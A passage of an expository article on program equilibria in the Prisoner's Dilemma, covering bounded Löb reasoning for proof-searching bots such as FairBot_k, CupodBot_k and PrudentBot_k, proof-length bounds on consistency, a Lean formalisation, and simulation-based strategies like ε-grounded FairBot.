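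Most of this allowance seems unnecessary. The proof uses G to cover the term 4f(k), but n can cover it, because k is below n and f grows more slowly than k. Only the 2·log m from writing down the opponent's parameter has to come from the allowance. By Critch's count, G(ℓ) = 2ℓ would be enough, or 2,000 characters in this example. A more careful count of the steps in S might raise the multiple, but the budget doesn't need a power as high as 17.

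The theorem does not give one threshold for all G-fair programs. The general argument includes S's proofs that A and B are G-fair, so programs that are harder to analyze may need larger budgets. A designer who has fixed a budget therefore can't be sure that their program will cooperate with every G-fair program.

### What the 2026 correction changes

The bounded theorem originally required only that the proof budget outgrow certain other lengths. The corrected version also requires that S can prove this. In the cooperation theorem, the budget is f, which we choose when writing the proof. An explicit choice such as (log k)^17 meets the corrected condition, because PA can prove that it outgrows any constant multiple of (log k)^16.

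G needs more care because it comes with the programs. In step 3, S has to prove that the budget is large enough for all large m and n. The 2016 statement allows any increasing G that is in fact large enough, even if S can't prove that it is. For such a G, S could not prove step 3, and the bounded theorem would lack its premise. The cooperation theorem must therefore also require that S can prove the bound on G, which is the same kind of correction the bounded theorem needs.

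Nothing changes for a designer who uses an explicit polynomial, since PA can prove the necessary inequalities. Nothing changes for plain FairBot_k playing against its copy either.

### A trusting program that defects against its copy

Critch and colleagues use these programs to model institutions as well as software, since a company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it. One of their designs is CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot_k searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

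CupodBot's behavior against DefectBot depends on its proof budget. CupodBot_10 cooperates and gets nothing, because ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. With a budget of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues estimate is around 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

An opponent can exploit CupodBot_k, but CupodBot_k never exploits its opponent, because it defects only when it has a proof that the opponent defects. FairBot_k can exploit its opponent, but no opponent can exploit it.

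For large k, two copies of CupodBot_k defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. Let d(k) be the statement "CupodBot_k defects against CupodBot_k". If d(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CupodBot_k finds it and defects, so S proves □_k d(k) → d(k) for all k. The bounded theorem then gives d(k), just as it gave cooperation between two copies of FairBot_k.

A larger budget therefore has opposite effects on the two programs. Two copies of CupodBot_10 find no proof, so they cooperate and earn 2 points each, while copies with very large budgets defect and earn 1 point each. Two FairBots go from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as their budgets grow. In both cases a large budget lets the programs find a self-fulfilling proof. The outcomes differ because CupodBot looks for a proof that its opponent defects, while FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

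### Programs that reason from their own choice

FairBot_k has to prove outright that its opponent cooperates. Two other designs by Critch and colleagues start from an assumption about their own move:

- **CIMCIC_k** ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof that if it cooperates, then its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.
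- **DIMDID_k** ("defect if my defection implies defection") looks for a proof that if it defects, then its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that CIMCIC_k, like FairBot_k, is unexploitable, even though it accepts a weaker statement. If CIMCIC_k cooperates, it has proved "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". A sound system proves only true statements, so the opponent cooperates as well.

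Proving that CIMCIC_k cooperates with an identical copy doesn't require Löb's theorem. Both halves of its sentence are then the same statement, that CIMCIC_k cooperates with CIMCIC_k, so the sentence has the form "if X, then X". S can prove this in a few lines without any evidence about what either copy would do on its own. The two copies therefore cooperate once their budgets are large enough for this proof. DIMDID_k's sentence about its copy has the same form, so two copies of DIMDID_k defect.

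CIMCIC_k also cooperates with FairBot_k for large k. Suppose S has a sufficiently short proof that both programs cooperate. This yields a proof that CIMCIC_k cooperates, so FairBot_k cooperates. It also yields a proof that FairBot_k cooperates, and therefore that FairBot_k cooperates if CIMCIC_k does, so CIMCIC_k cooperates. S can prove that such a short proof implies mutual cooperation, so by the bounded theorem both programs cooperate. Extracting each statement takes a few extra characters, so we apply the theorem with a budget slightly below k.

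A related program, DIMCID_k ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), looks for a proof that if it cooperates, then its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that against any given opponent, including CooperateBot, DIMCID_k defects once k is large enough. Its rule sounds like a way to avoid being exploited while still cooperating with a cooperative opponent, and Example 5.3(a) in Critch and colleagues' paper wrongly has it cooperate with CooperateBot.

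To see why, fix an opponent, and let p be "DIMCID_k defects" and q be "the opponent defects".

1. DIMCID_k looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is logically the same as "p or q".
2. If p has a short proof, then "p or q" has one that is only slightly longer.
3. DIMCID_k finds this proof and defects, which makes p true.
4. S can prove the implication from a short proof of p to p, so the bounded theorem gives p for large k.

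The argument does not depend on the opponent's behavior. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID_k defects also proves the sentence that makes it defect. CIMCIC_k does not have this problem, even though its sentence is also true if it defects. If CIMCIC_k had a short enough proof that it defects, it could prove its sentence and would cooperate, contradicting the proof, so a sound system has no such short proof.

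Critch had reported similar behavior years earlier in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, where a bounded program called IndignationBot defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. The refutation of Example 5.3(a) shows that even people who design and study these programs can easily misjudge them.

It also settles one of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper, the outcome of FairBot_k against DIMCID_k. DIMCID_k defects for all large k, so FairBot_k finds no proof that DIMCID_k cooperates, and both defect. Duclaux and colleagues answer another by writing a version of PrudentBot with a finite budget. It cooperates if it can prove within k characters that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it is still unknown whether it cooperates with FairBot_k or with a copy of itself. A third, CupodBot_k against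 CIMCIC_k, remains open. Critch and colleagues had already ruled out that CupodBot_k defects while CIMCIC_k cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show which of the other three outcomes follows from what the two programs can prove within k characters. In all these open cases, the answer depends on how many characters it takes to prove that a proof search has failed.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

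The outcome of FairBot_k against CupodBot_k was another of the open problems. FairBot_k is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot_k defects, but the other three outcomes seemed possible. Löb's theorem doesn't settle which one occurs. CupodBot_k cooperates when its search fails, so a proof that it cooperates would have to show that the search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with what they call a transposition argument. Exchanging C and D everywhere in FairBot_k's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, produces CupodBot_k. They exchange the two moves in the proofs as well:

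1. The axiom about the constants for the two moves doesn't specify which of them is 0 and which is 1, and the system includes this axiom in both orders.
2. Take any proof and exchange the two constants throughout. The logical steps remain valid, because the rules of logic do not depend on which constant appears. The axioms of PA do not mention the constants, and the extra axiom turns into its other version. The result is another valid proof.
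3. The new proof has the same number of symbols as the old one. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the exchanged sentence does.
4. FairBot_k looks for a proof of "CupodBot_k plays C against FairBot_k". Exchanging the moves turns this into "FairBot_k plays D against CupodBot_k", which is the sentence that CupodBot_k tries to prove.
5. The two searches have the same budget, so either both succeed or both fail.
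6. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CupodBot_k would defect. FairBot_k would then have proved a false sentence, which a sound system rules out.
7. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates.

None of these steps requires k to be large, so the result holds for every budget. CupodBot_k cooperates, but FairBot_k can't prove this and defects, so FairBot_k earns 3 points and CupodBot_k earns nothing.

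Step 4 relies on how the sentences refer to programs. Duclaux and colleagues build the two constants into each program's name. FairBot_k and CupodBot_k share one code number, the smaller of the two programs' own code numbers. Each name combines this shared number with the two constants, which specify where each move goes in the code. The two names list the constants in opposite orders, so exchanging the constants turns one name into the other. If the sentences instead referred to each program by an ordinary code number, as is normal in arithmetic, exchanging the constants would not change that number, and the exchanged sentence would still be about the original program.

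The same method shows that any program and its transposed version make opposite moves when they meet. DIMDID_k is the transposed version of CIMCIC_k, so one of them cooperates and the other defects. CIMCIC_k must be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. Transposition also shows that if two copies of FairBot_k cooperate at a particular budget, two copies of CupodBot_k defect at the same budget.

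This works only if the proof system treats the two moves symmetrically. If it represented C as 0 and D as 1, exchanging them could turn a true statement of arithmetic into a false one. If the names of the two constants had different lengths, the proof lengths would no longer match exactly. Critch and colleagues asked the question about an unspecified extension of PA, so the 2026 result settles it for Duclaux and colleagues' system but not necessarily for every system the original question allowed.

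### Every budget or only large ones

Duclaux and colleagues distinguish outcomes that hold at every proof budget from those that hold only when the budget k is sufficiently large. The budget must be large enough for a proof when an outcome requires a search to succeed. It makes no difference when the search must fail because the sentence is false, since a sound system cannot prove a false sentence. In the table, the first letter is the move of the program named first.

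| Match | Moves | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k and DefectBot | D, D | every k |
| CupodBot_k and CooperateBot | C, C | every k |
| FairBot_k and CupodBot_k | D, C | every k |
| CIMCIC_k and DIMDID_k | D, C | every k |
| FairBot_k and CooperateBot | C, C | large k |
| CupodBot_k and DefectBot | D, D | large k |
| FairBot_k and its copy | C, C | large k |
| CupodBot_k and its copy | D, D | large k |
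| CIMCIC_k and its copy | C, C | large k |
| DIMDID_k and its copy | D, D | large k |
| FairBot_k and CIMCIC_k | C, C | large k |
| FairBot_k and DIMCID_k | D, D | large k |

FairBot_k and CIMCIC_k are also unexploitable at every budget. A designer who chooses too small a k may miss cooperation, but won't get the payoff of 0. Mutual cooperation that depends on finding a proof is guaranteed only when k is above a threshold, and none of these results gives the threshold's value.

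Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof exists without writing it down, even for FairBot_k against CooperateBot, where it should be short. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a sentence has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. The sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" is true in every model, so it has a proof of some fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. As k grows, the budget eventually exceeds the total length, but the argument doesn't establish how large k must be.

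### From nine programs to twelve in Lean

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, the earlier of the two Lean projects, contains nine programs, which make 45 possible matches, counting each program against its own copy. The researchers first proved the outcomes by hand in Lean. They then built an automated pipeline that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and tries to prove in Lean how the strategy behaves. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without human help. People had already proved these outcomes, so the figure doesn't measure how often the pipeline would succeed on new matches.

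The version that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026 is much larger, with about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 20,000 of the lines cover the matches between twelve programs. Some of these programs search for proofs, while others always make the same move or simulate their opponent.

Lean checks proofs about what the programs would do if they ran. It does not run the proof searches, which would take far too long. Each theorem about a match must state whether the outcome holds at every budget or only at sufficiently large ones, so Lean checks this too. Both programs have the same budget in every match, so the matches do not cover the unequal budgets in Critch's theorem for G-fair programs.

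Duclaux and colleagues used these outcomes to calculate the equilibria of a game in which each player chooses a program from a fixed list, possibly at random. For a list of eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups: in one the programs always cooperate, in another they always defect, and in the third both programs cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses FairBot_k with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. CooperateBot can appear alongside FairBot_k, but a population of only CooperateBots would give players a reason to switch to DefectBot.

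The calculation assumes outcomes for two matches whose true outcomes are unknown. Assuming the opposite outcomes leaves the fully cooperative group unchanged. The twelve programs have 78 possible matches, and the Lean development proves the outcomes of 69. For the other nine, it proves what would happen in each possible case, but which case applies depends on whether a program can prove, within its budget, a sentence that is true only because another search failed.

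## Why a failed search is hard to prove

When a program's search succeeds, the proof it found is evidence of the success, and another program can verify that proof with an amount of work given by the proof expansion function E. A failed search leaves no such proof. Checking every possible text would show that the search failed, but this takes time exponential in k. Any shorter demonstration has to be a general argument about the proof system, and Gödel's second theorem limits such arguments. This affects every program whose decision depends on another program's search having failed.

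### PrudentBot and its second proof system

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot, gaining the extra point that FairBot gives up by cooperating. They defend this with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay home or go out and infect their friends, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something severe. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return for a mild cold. Critch and colleagues add that programs that exploit CooperateBots could drive them out of a population, making it harder for DefectBots to survive.

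PrudentBot cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. Condition 1 makes PrudentBot unexploitable, and condition 2 excludes CooperateBot.

FairBot meets condition 2, but PA alone can't prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove any sentence to be unprovable in PA. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent, and PA+1's extra axiom rules that out.

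PA can also verify that PA+1 has this proof. PrudentBot's rule against FairBot therefore reduces to condition 1 within PA. Condition 1 is FairBot's rule, so the Löb argument for two FairBots shows that both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy for the same reason. If condition 2 used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and its copy.

Considering only how the opponent plays against PrudentBot itself would not avoid the problem. Barasz and colleagues prove this for any program X whose move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X therefore makes the same move against both opponents, so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

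### The same check with a finite budget

Duclaux and colleagues have every program search for proofs in the same system S, so their PrudentBot_k can't use a stronger system. It doesn't strictly need one, because S can always confirm a particular failed search by exhaustive checking. The obstacle is now the length of the proof, so PrudentBot_k needs a larger budget in place of PA+1.

Let Con(n) be the sentence of S that means "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". If S proves that a search with budget k failed, it can also prove Con(n) for some n slightly below k. Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few more lines, so if S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k characters, the search would have succeeded, whatever short sentence it was looking for.

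To cooperate with FairBot_k, PrudentBot_k must prove within k characters that FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails. This requires S to have a proof of Con at about k that is at most about k characters long.

### AntiBot

One might expect a program with budget k to be able to prove, within k characters, that any given search with the same budget failed. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

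```
def AntiBot_k(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a proof that AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D:
            return C
    return D
```

Suppose that whenever a search with budget k fails, S can prove within k characters that the program makes its default move. Now let AntiBot_k play against a copy of itself.

1. If S had a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot_k defects, AntiBot_k would find it and cooperate. S would have proved a false sentence, which a sound system can't do.
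2. So there is no such proof. The search fails, and AntiBot_k defects by default.
3. By our supposition, S can prove within k characters that AntiBot_k defects. This contradicts step 2.

For every k, at least one failed search has no certificate of k characters or fewer. The argument doesn't show that this is true of every failed search. AntiBot_k's failure requires an unusually long certificate because the sentence AntiBot_k searches for is about its own search.

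### Bounds on the length of a consistency proof

AntiBot_k's sentence amounts to "I have no proof of at most k characters". Harvey Friedman used a sentence of this kind in 1979 to show that proofs of Con(n) can't be very short. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes the method. In terms of AntiBot_k, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that "AntiBot_k defects" has a proof of at most k characters. AntiBot_k then finds it and cooperates.
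2. S can verify this with a second proof of about E(k) characters. It has now proved both that AntiBot_k defects and that it cooperates, which is a contradiction of about k + E(k) characters.
3. So if S has no contradiction of that length, AntiBot_k defects. S can prove this implication briefly.
4. Any proof that AntiBot_k defects is longer than k characters. A proof of Con(n), where n is about k + E(k), must therefore be nearly k characters long or longer.

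The resulting bound depends on how efficiently S verifies proofs. If E(k) is k^16, with the exponent taken from Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, then n is about k^16 and the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least about n^(1/16) characters. In general, the lower bound is n^ε for some positive ε that depends on the system.

This implies Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If S could prove "for all n, Con(n)", we could substitute any particular n and get a proof of Con(n) about log n characters long, which is shorter than n^ε for large n.

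Friedman also asked whether Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length. Pudlák showed in 1986 that it does, for a wide class of theories including PA. One way to prove a theory consistent is to define truth for its sentences, show that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, and conclude that no proof ends in a contradiction. PA can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for formulas of limited complexity, and a proof of n characters contains only such formulas.

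Pudlák reports better bounds for systems with Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof name an object that has some property and then use the name without restating the property. In the table, a sequential theory is one that can code finite sequences of its own objects.

| Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|
| at least n^ε | all consistent theories above a weak base arithmetic |
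| at least a constant times n/(log n)² | systems with the C-rule |
| at most a polynomial in n | finitely axiomatized sequential theories, PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory |
| at most a constant times n | finitely axiomatized sequential theories with the C-rule |

For n equal to one million, n^(1/16) is between 2 and 3, so that bound is almost useless. The bound n/(log n)² is about 2,500 if we leave out its constant. PrudentBot_k's behavior depends on whether a proof of about n characters exists, which we can't determine from the table. Even a linear upper bound would not be enough if its constant were 10.

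The answer may also depend on the proof format in which characters are counted. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that the usual formats can be converted into one another with at most polynomial growth. Such a conversion preserves the polynomial upper bound, but it could turn a proof of n characters into one of n².

### A match that depends on consistency

CupodTrollBot_k is a very simple program that shows the problem. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is literally CupodBot_k, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. FairBot_k is a different program, so a sound proof system cannot prove that FairBot_k is CupodBot_k. CupodTrollBot_k therefore cooperates with FairBot_k for every k.

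Whether FairBot_k cooperates in return is an open problem. Because we trust S to be sound, we know that CupodTrollBot_k's search fails. But FairBot_k has to find a proof in S of at most k characters, and S does not have its own soundness as an axiom.

Duclaux and colleagues show how much would follow if such a proof existed:

1. Suppose S proves within k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k.
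2. From the source code, S can infer that CupodTrollBot_k's search failed.
3. If S had a contradiction of at most k − O(log k) symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that FairBot_k is CupodBot_k, and the search would have succeeded.
4. So S can conclude Con(k − O(log k)). Together with the proof from step 1, this takes at most k + O((log k)²) symbols.

Here O(log k) is a quantity at most a constant times log k. For k around one million, log k is about 20 and its square about 400, so these terms are small compared with k unless the constants are large. Proving that the match ends in cooperation would thus give a proof of Con at about k with about k symbols.

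The converse nearly holds. S can refute "FairBot_k is CupodBot_k" with a short proof, since the two programs have different code numbers. If CupodTrollBot_k found a proof of that sentence, S would therefore have a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k. So if S can prove Con for a bound slightly above k, and that proof is slightly shorter than k, FairBot_k should cooperate.

The AntiBot case doesn't determine the outcome of the match, because CupodTrollBot_k's failure could be much easier to certify. To certify AntiBot_k's failure by the argument above, S has to rule out contradictions of up to about k + E(k) characters. For CupodTrollBot_k, it only has to rule out contradictions of up to slightly more than k characters.

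### How the Lean project reports the open matches

For FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot_k, the Lean development proves two implications for all large k. If FairBot_k's sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs cooperate. If it has none, FairBot_k defects and CupodTrollBot_k cooperates. Whether such a proof exists is undecided, and Duclaux and colleagues call this condition the hinge of the match. By convention, their main tables show the outcome with no such proof and mark each entry where they do this. They also repeat their analysis on the opposite assumption.

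If no proof of this kind fits within the budget, PrudentBot_k defects against all 14 listed programs, including its own copy, as DefectBot would. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with FairBot_k, CIMCIC_k, its own copy and EBot, a program that simulates its opponent.

The difficulty remains even when one bot simulates the other. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. FairBot_k defects in this simulation, so DBot cooperates with it without proving anything. But to cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove that DBot cooperates, which means proving that its own search against DefectBot fails.

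The two open matches in the equilibrium calculations are FairBot_k against DBot and FairBot_k against EBot. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With FairBot_k defecting in both open matches, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. With mutual cooperation in both, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. In the second case FairBot_k earns 2 points from DBot and EBot instead of 3, so its advantage is smaller.

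### Giving PrudentBot a larger second budget

PrudentBot can use a different budget for each condition. Suppose it looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and a proof of at most M characters that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For any k and M, no opponent can exploit it and it defects against CooperateBot, because these results require only soundness.

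PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot_k only if M is large enough for a proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. That proof requires Con(n) for an n slightly above k. Pudlák's upper bound implies that some polynomial in k is large enough for M. With such an M, PrudentBot always finds the proof, which meets its second condition. Its first condition is the same as FairBot_k's rule, so the bounded Löb theorem should give mutual cooperation for large k.

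Two copies of PrudentBot should cooperate too. Each must prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and a copy defects as soon as either of its searches fails. The k-character search fails, and proving this again takes only Con slightly above k. Neither copy has to certify that the other's M-character search fails, which would take more than its own budget of M.

The bounded Löb theorem requires S itself to prove, for all large k at once, that the M-character search succeeds, and this step still needs a proof. The existence of a short proof for each k isn't enough, and the same distinction led to the 2026 correction. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) gives such a result for certain theories with finitely many axioms. An algorithm constructs the proofs of Con(n) in polynomial time, and a weak arithmetic proves that they are correct. PA has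 infinitely many axioms, so Duclaux and colleagues' system would need its own version of the result.

No fixed M is large enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with every FairBot. A proof that FairBot_n defects against DefectBot can be turned into a proof of Con at about n, so it must have at least about n^ε characters. If n is so large that n^ε is well above M, PrudentBot can't find the proof and defects, and FairBot_n then defects as well. If M lies between the lower bound and the known upper bound on the proof's length, the outcome is unknown.

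A designer can avoid this limit by using a second proof system. If PrudentBot checks the second condition in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, it can prove Con(n) by substituting n into the axiom, which, as Pudlák points out, takes only about log n characters. A budget of k for both conditions should then be enough, even against FairBots with far larger budgets. Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all the programs that Barasz and colleagues had described. For PrudentBot, a larger second budget or a stronger second system appears to work, but whether it can work with one budget and one system remains open.

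### Opponents that use a stronger system

The polynomial bound applies when both programs search for proofs in the same system. If FairBot_n instead searches in PA+1 while PrudentBot checks it in PA, PrudentBot needs a PA proof that no PA+1 proof of up to about n characters ends in a contradiction.

Pudlák asked in 1986 whether a theory T has polynomial-length proofs of such statements about T plus the axiom that T is consistent. He conjectures that it doesn't. If he is right, no polynomial in n would be a large enough budget for the check. Freund and Pakhomov point out that a proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard to find. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), if the conjecture is true and someone trusts only a weaker system than PA, any consistency proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the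 proof itself.

PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency even for some systems stronger than itself. Freund and Pakhomov prove this for PA plus an axiom called slow consistency, which asserts that each fragment of PA is consistent if a certain extremely long computation finishes. PA can't prove this axiom, so a FairBot that adds it to PA has a strictly stronger system than a PrudentBot limited to PA. The PrudentBot could still check this FairBot with a polynomial budget.

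## Randomised simulation and uncertainty about the opponent's code

A program can run its opponent's code and look at the result instead of proving what the opponent will do. It then does not have to certify that a proof search failed, and it can deal with opponents whose code is too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. Levine counts simulation as a third family of strategies, after CliqueBot and FairBot. Two programs that simply run each other never finish, but a small amount of randomness is enough to make them stop.

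### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent. It is now known as ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small fixed probability:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When the program plays against a copy of itself, it cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the copy, which follows the same rule. The chance that at least n simulations start is (1−ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability one. The innermost program returns C and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

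Let N be the expected number of programs that run, including the first. The first program always runs, and with probability 1−ε it starts a copy that follows the same rule. So N = 1 + (1−ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. Excluding the first program, the expected number of simulations is 1/ε − 1 = (1−ε)/ε.

The two players don't have to use the same ε. The simulations end as long as one player's ε is above zero.

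### How large ε can be

DefectBot earns 3 points when grounded FairBot cooperates blindly, which happens with probability ε, and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 3ε + (1−ε) = 1 + 2ε. A cooperating opponent earns 2, so constant defection doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/2. (The limit depends on the payoffs. A later paper by Oesterheld uses 3, 0, 4 and 1 in place of 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the limit becomes 2/3.)

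An opponent could also defect only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with grounded FairBot with probability q. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q, but with its own random choices. The average payoffs are then:

- 1 + 2ε + (1−2ε)q for the opponent
- 1 − ε + (1+ε)q for grounded FairBot

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Two grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

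Grounded FairBot is not unexploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. But its average payoff never falls below 1−ε, and no opponent outscores it by more than 3ε on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss and makes the simulations longer:

| ε | Expected simulations in self-play | DefectBot earns | Grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
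| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

These are averages, and a single match can go worse. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the simulated toss may come up C and the real one D, which gives grounded FairBot a payoff of 0. For small ε, this happens about a quarter of the time. The opposite result, which gives it 3, is about as common.

Oesterheld compares grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's nested simulations resemble a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Against constant defection, tit for tat falls 3 points behind in the first round and ties every later one. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the deficit is 3ε per round, the same as grounded FairBot's. Oesterheld's 2018 paper turns other strategies that react only to the opponent's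 last move into programs in the same way.

### Long simulations and unconditional cooperators

In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objects that two copies with a very small ε simulate each other for a long time and learn nothing from it. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the simulation at random, and work out the final move without running every level.

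Time limits are a more serious problem. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. It can time out against grounded FairBot even though the two could otherwise cooperate. With ε = 0.01, two grounded FairBots need at least 100 simulations in about 37% of matches, so a limit at that depth would often prevent cooperation.

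Like FairBot, Grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Filan finds this disappointing, but Oesterheld is less sure that it's a mistake. A player might choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program on the list cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against this player's CooperateBot gains a point, but the second program will then defect against it. Whether to exploit a CooperateBot therefore depends on how likely it is that a strategic player submitted it.

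### Simulation against proof

If one designer chooses simulation and another chooses proof search, their programs can still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proves this for grounded FairBot and FairBot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Let A be the sentence "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and B the sentence "FairBot cooperates with grounded FairBot".

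1. PA proves □A → B, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A.
2. PA proves B → A, because grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move. If FairBot cooperates, both routes lead to C.
3. Together these give □A → A, so PA proves A by Löb's theorem.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and grounded FairBot therefore cooperates too.

Oesterheld gives the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input, so that PA can prove statements about a program that makes random choices. If ε is 2^−n, the program cooperates at once when the first n bits are all 0. Sentence A is then the statement that the program cooperates whatever the bits are, and PA can prove line 2 by considering two cases. No step requires assigning a probability to a mathematical statement.

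CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also cooperates with grounded FairBot. The sentence it has to prove has the same form as line 2, so the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1−ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

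The note ignores limits on proof length, but the argument for FairBot should carry over to FairBot_k. Lines 1 and 2 have the same short proof for every k, so the bounded Löb theorem applies when k is large. But the match would be very slow because grounded FairBot usually has to run FairBot_k's entire proof search.

The obstacle that leaves PrudentBot_k's match with FairBot_k open does not arise when the opponent simulates. Grounded FairBot runs DefectBot instead of searching for a proof about it, so PA can prove that grounded FairBot usually defects against DefectBot without having to certify that a proof search failed. This proof has a fixed length, so with the threshold θ, a PrudentBot_k that has one budget and one proof system should cooperate with grounded FairBot once k is large enough.

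### More than two players

With three players, a grounded program would have to simulate both opponents, so each run starts 2(1−ε) further runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one and the number of runs tends to grow. The process then finishes only with probability ε/(1−ε), which is about 1% for ε = 0.01.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and computes T, the count of numbers before the first one below ε.

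- If T is 0, the program plays its opening move.
- Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list. Removing the first number takes them back one round in an imagined repeated game, removing two takes them back two rounds, and so on.
- It then chooses its move from the whole history of the imagined game.

Every simulation reaches the same small number at the end of the count, so none goes more than T levels deep. The programs halt with probability one, but if ε is small the expected running time is infinite, because the rare long simulations take so much time. Most of the computation is repeated, so if each program stores the results it has already calculated, the expected time is finite and grows polynomially with 1/ε, provided the rule for choosing moves is itself fast.

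The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether the players share their random numbers. If they do, the programs can achieve almost everything that program equilibria allow. Cooper and colleagues prove that every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff results from some equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when all the others choose their moves to keep it low. The players must coordinate by using the same ε, the same list and the same way of counting rounds. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

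If each player has a private list, the players imagine different histories and may fail to punish a deviation together. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can stop the defector if both hire a lawyer, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer has no effect.

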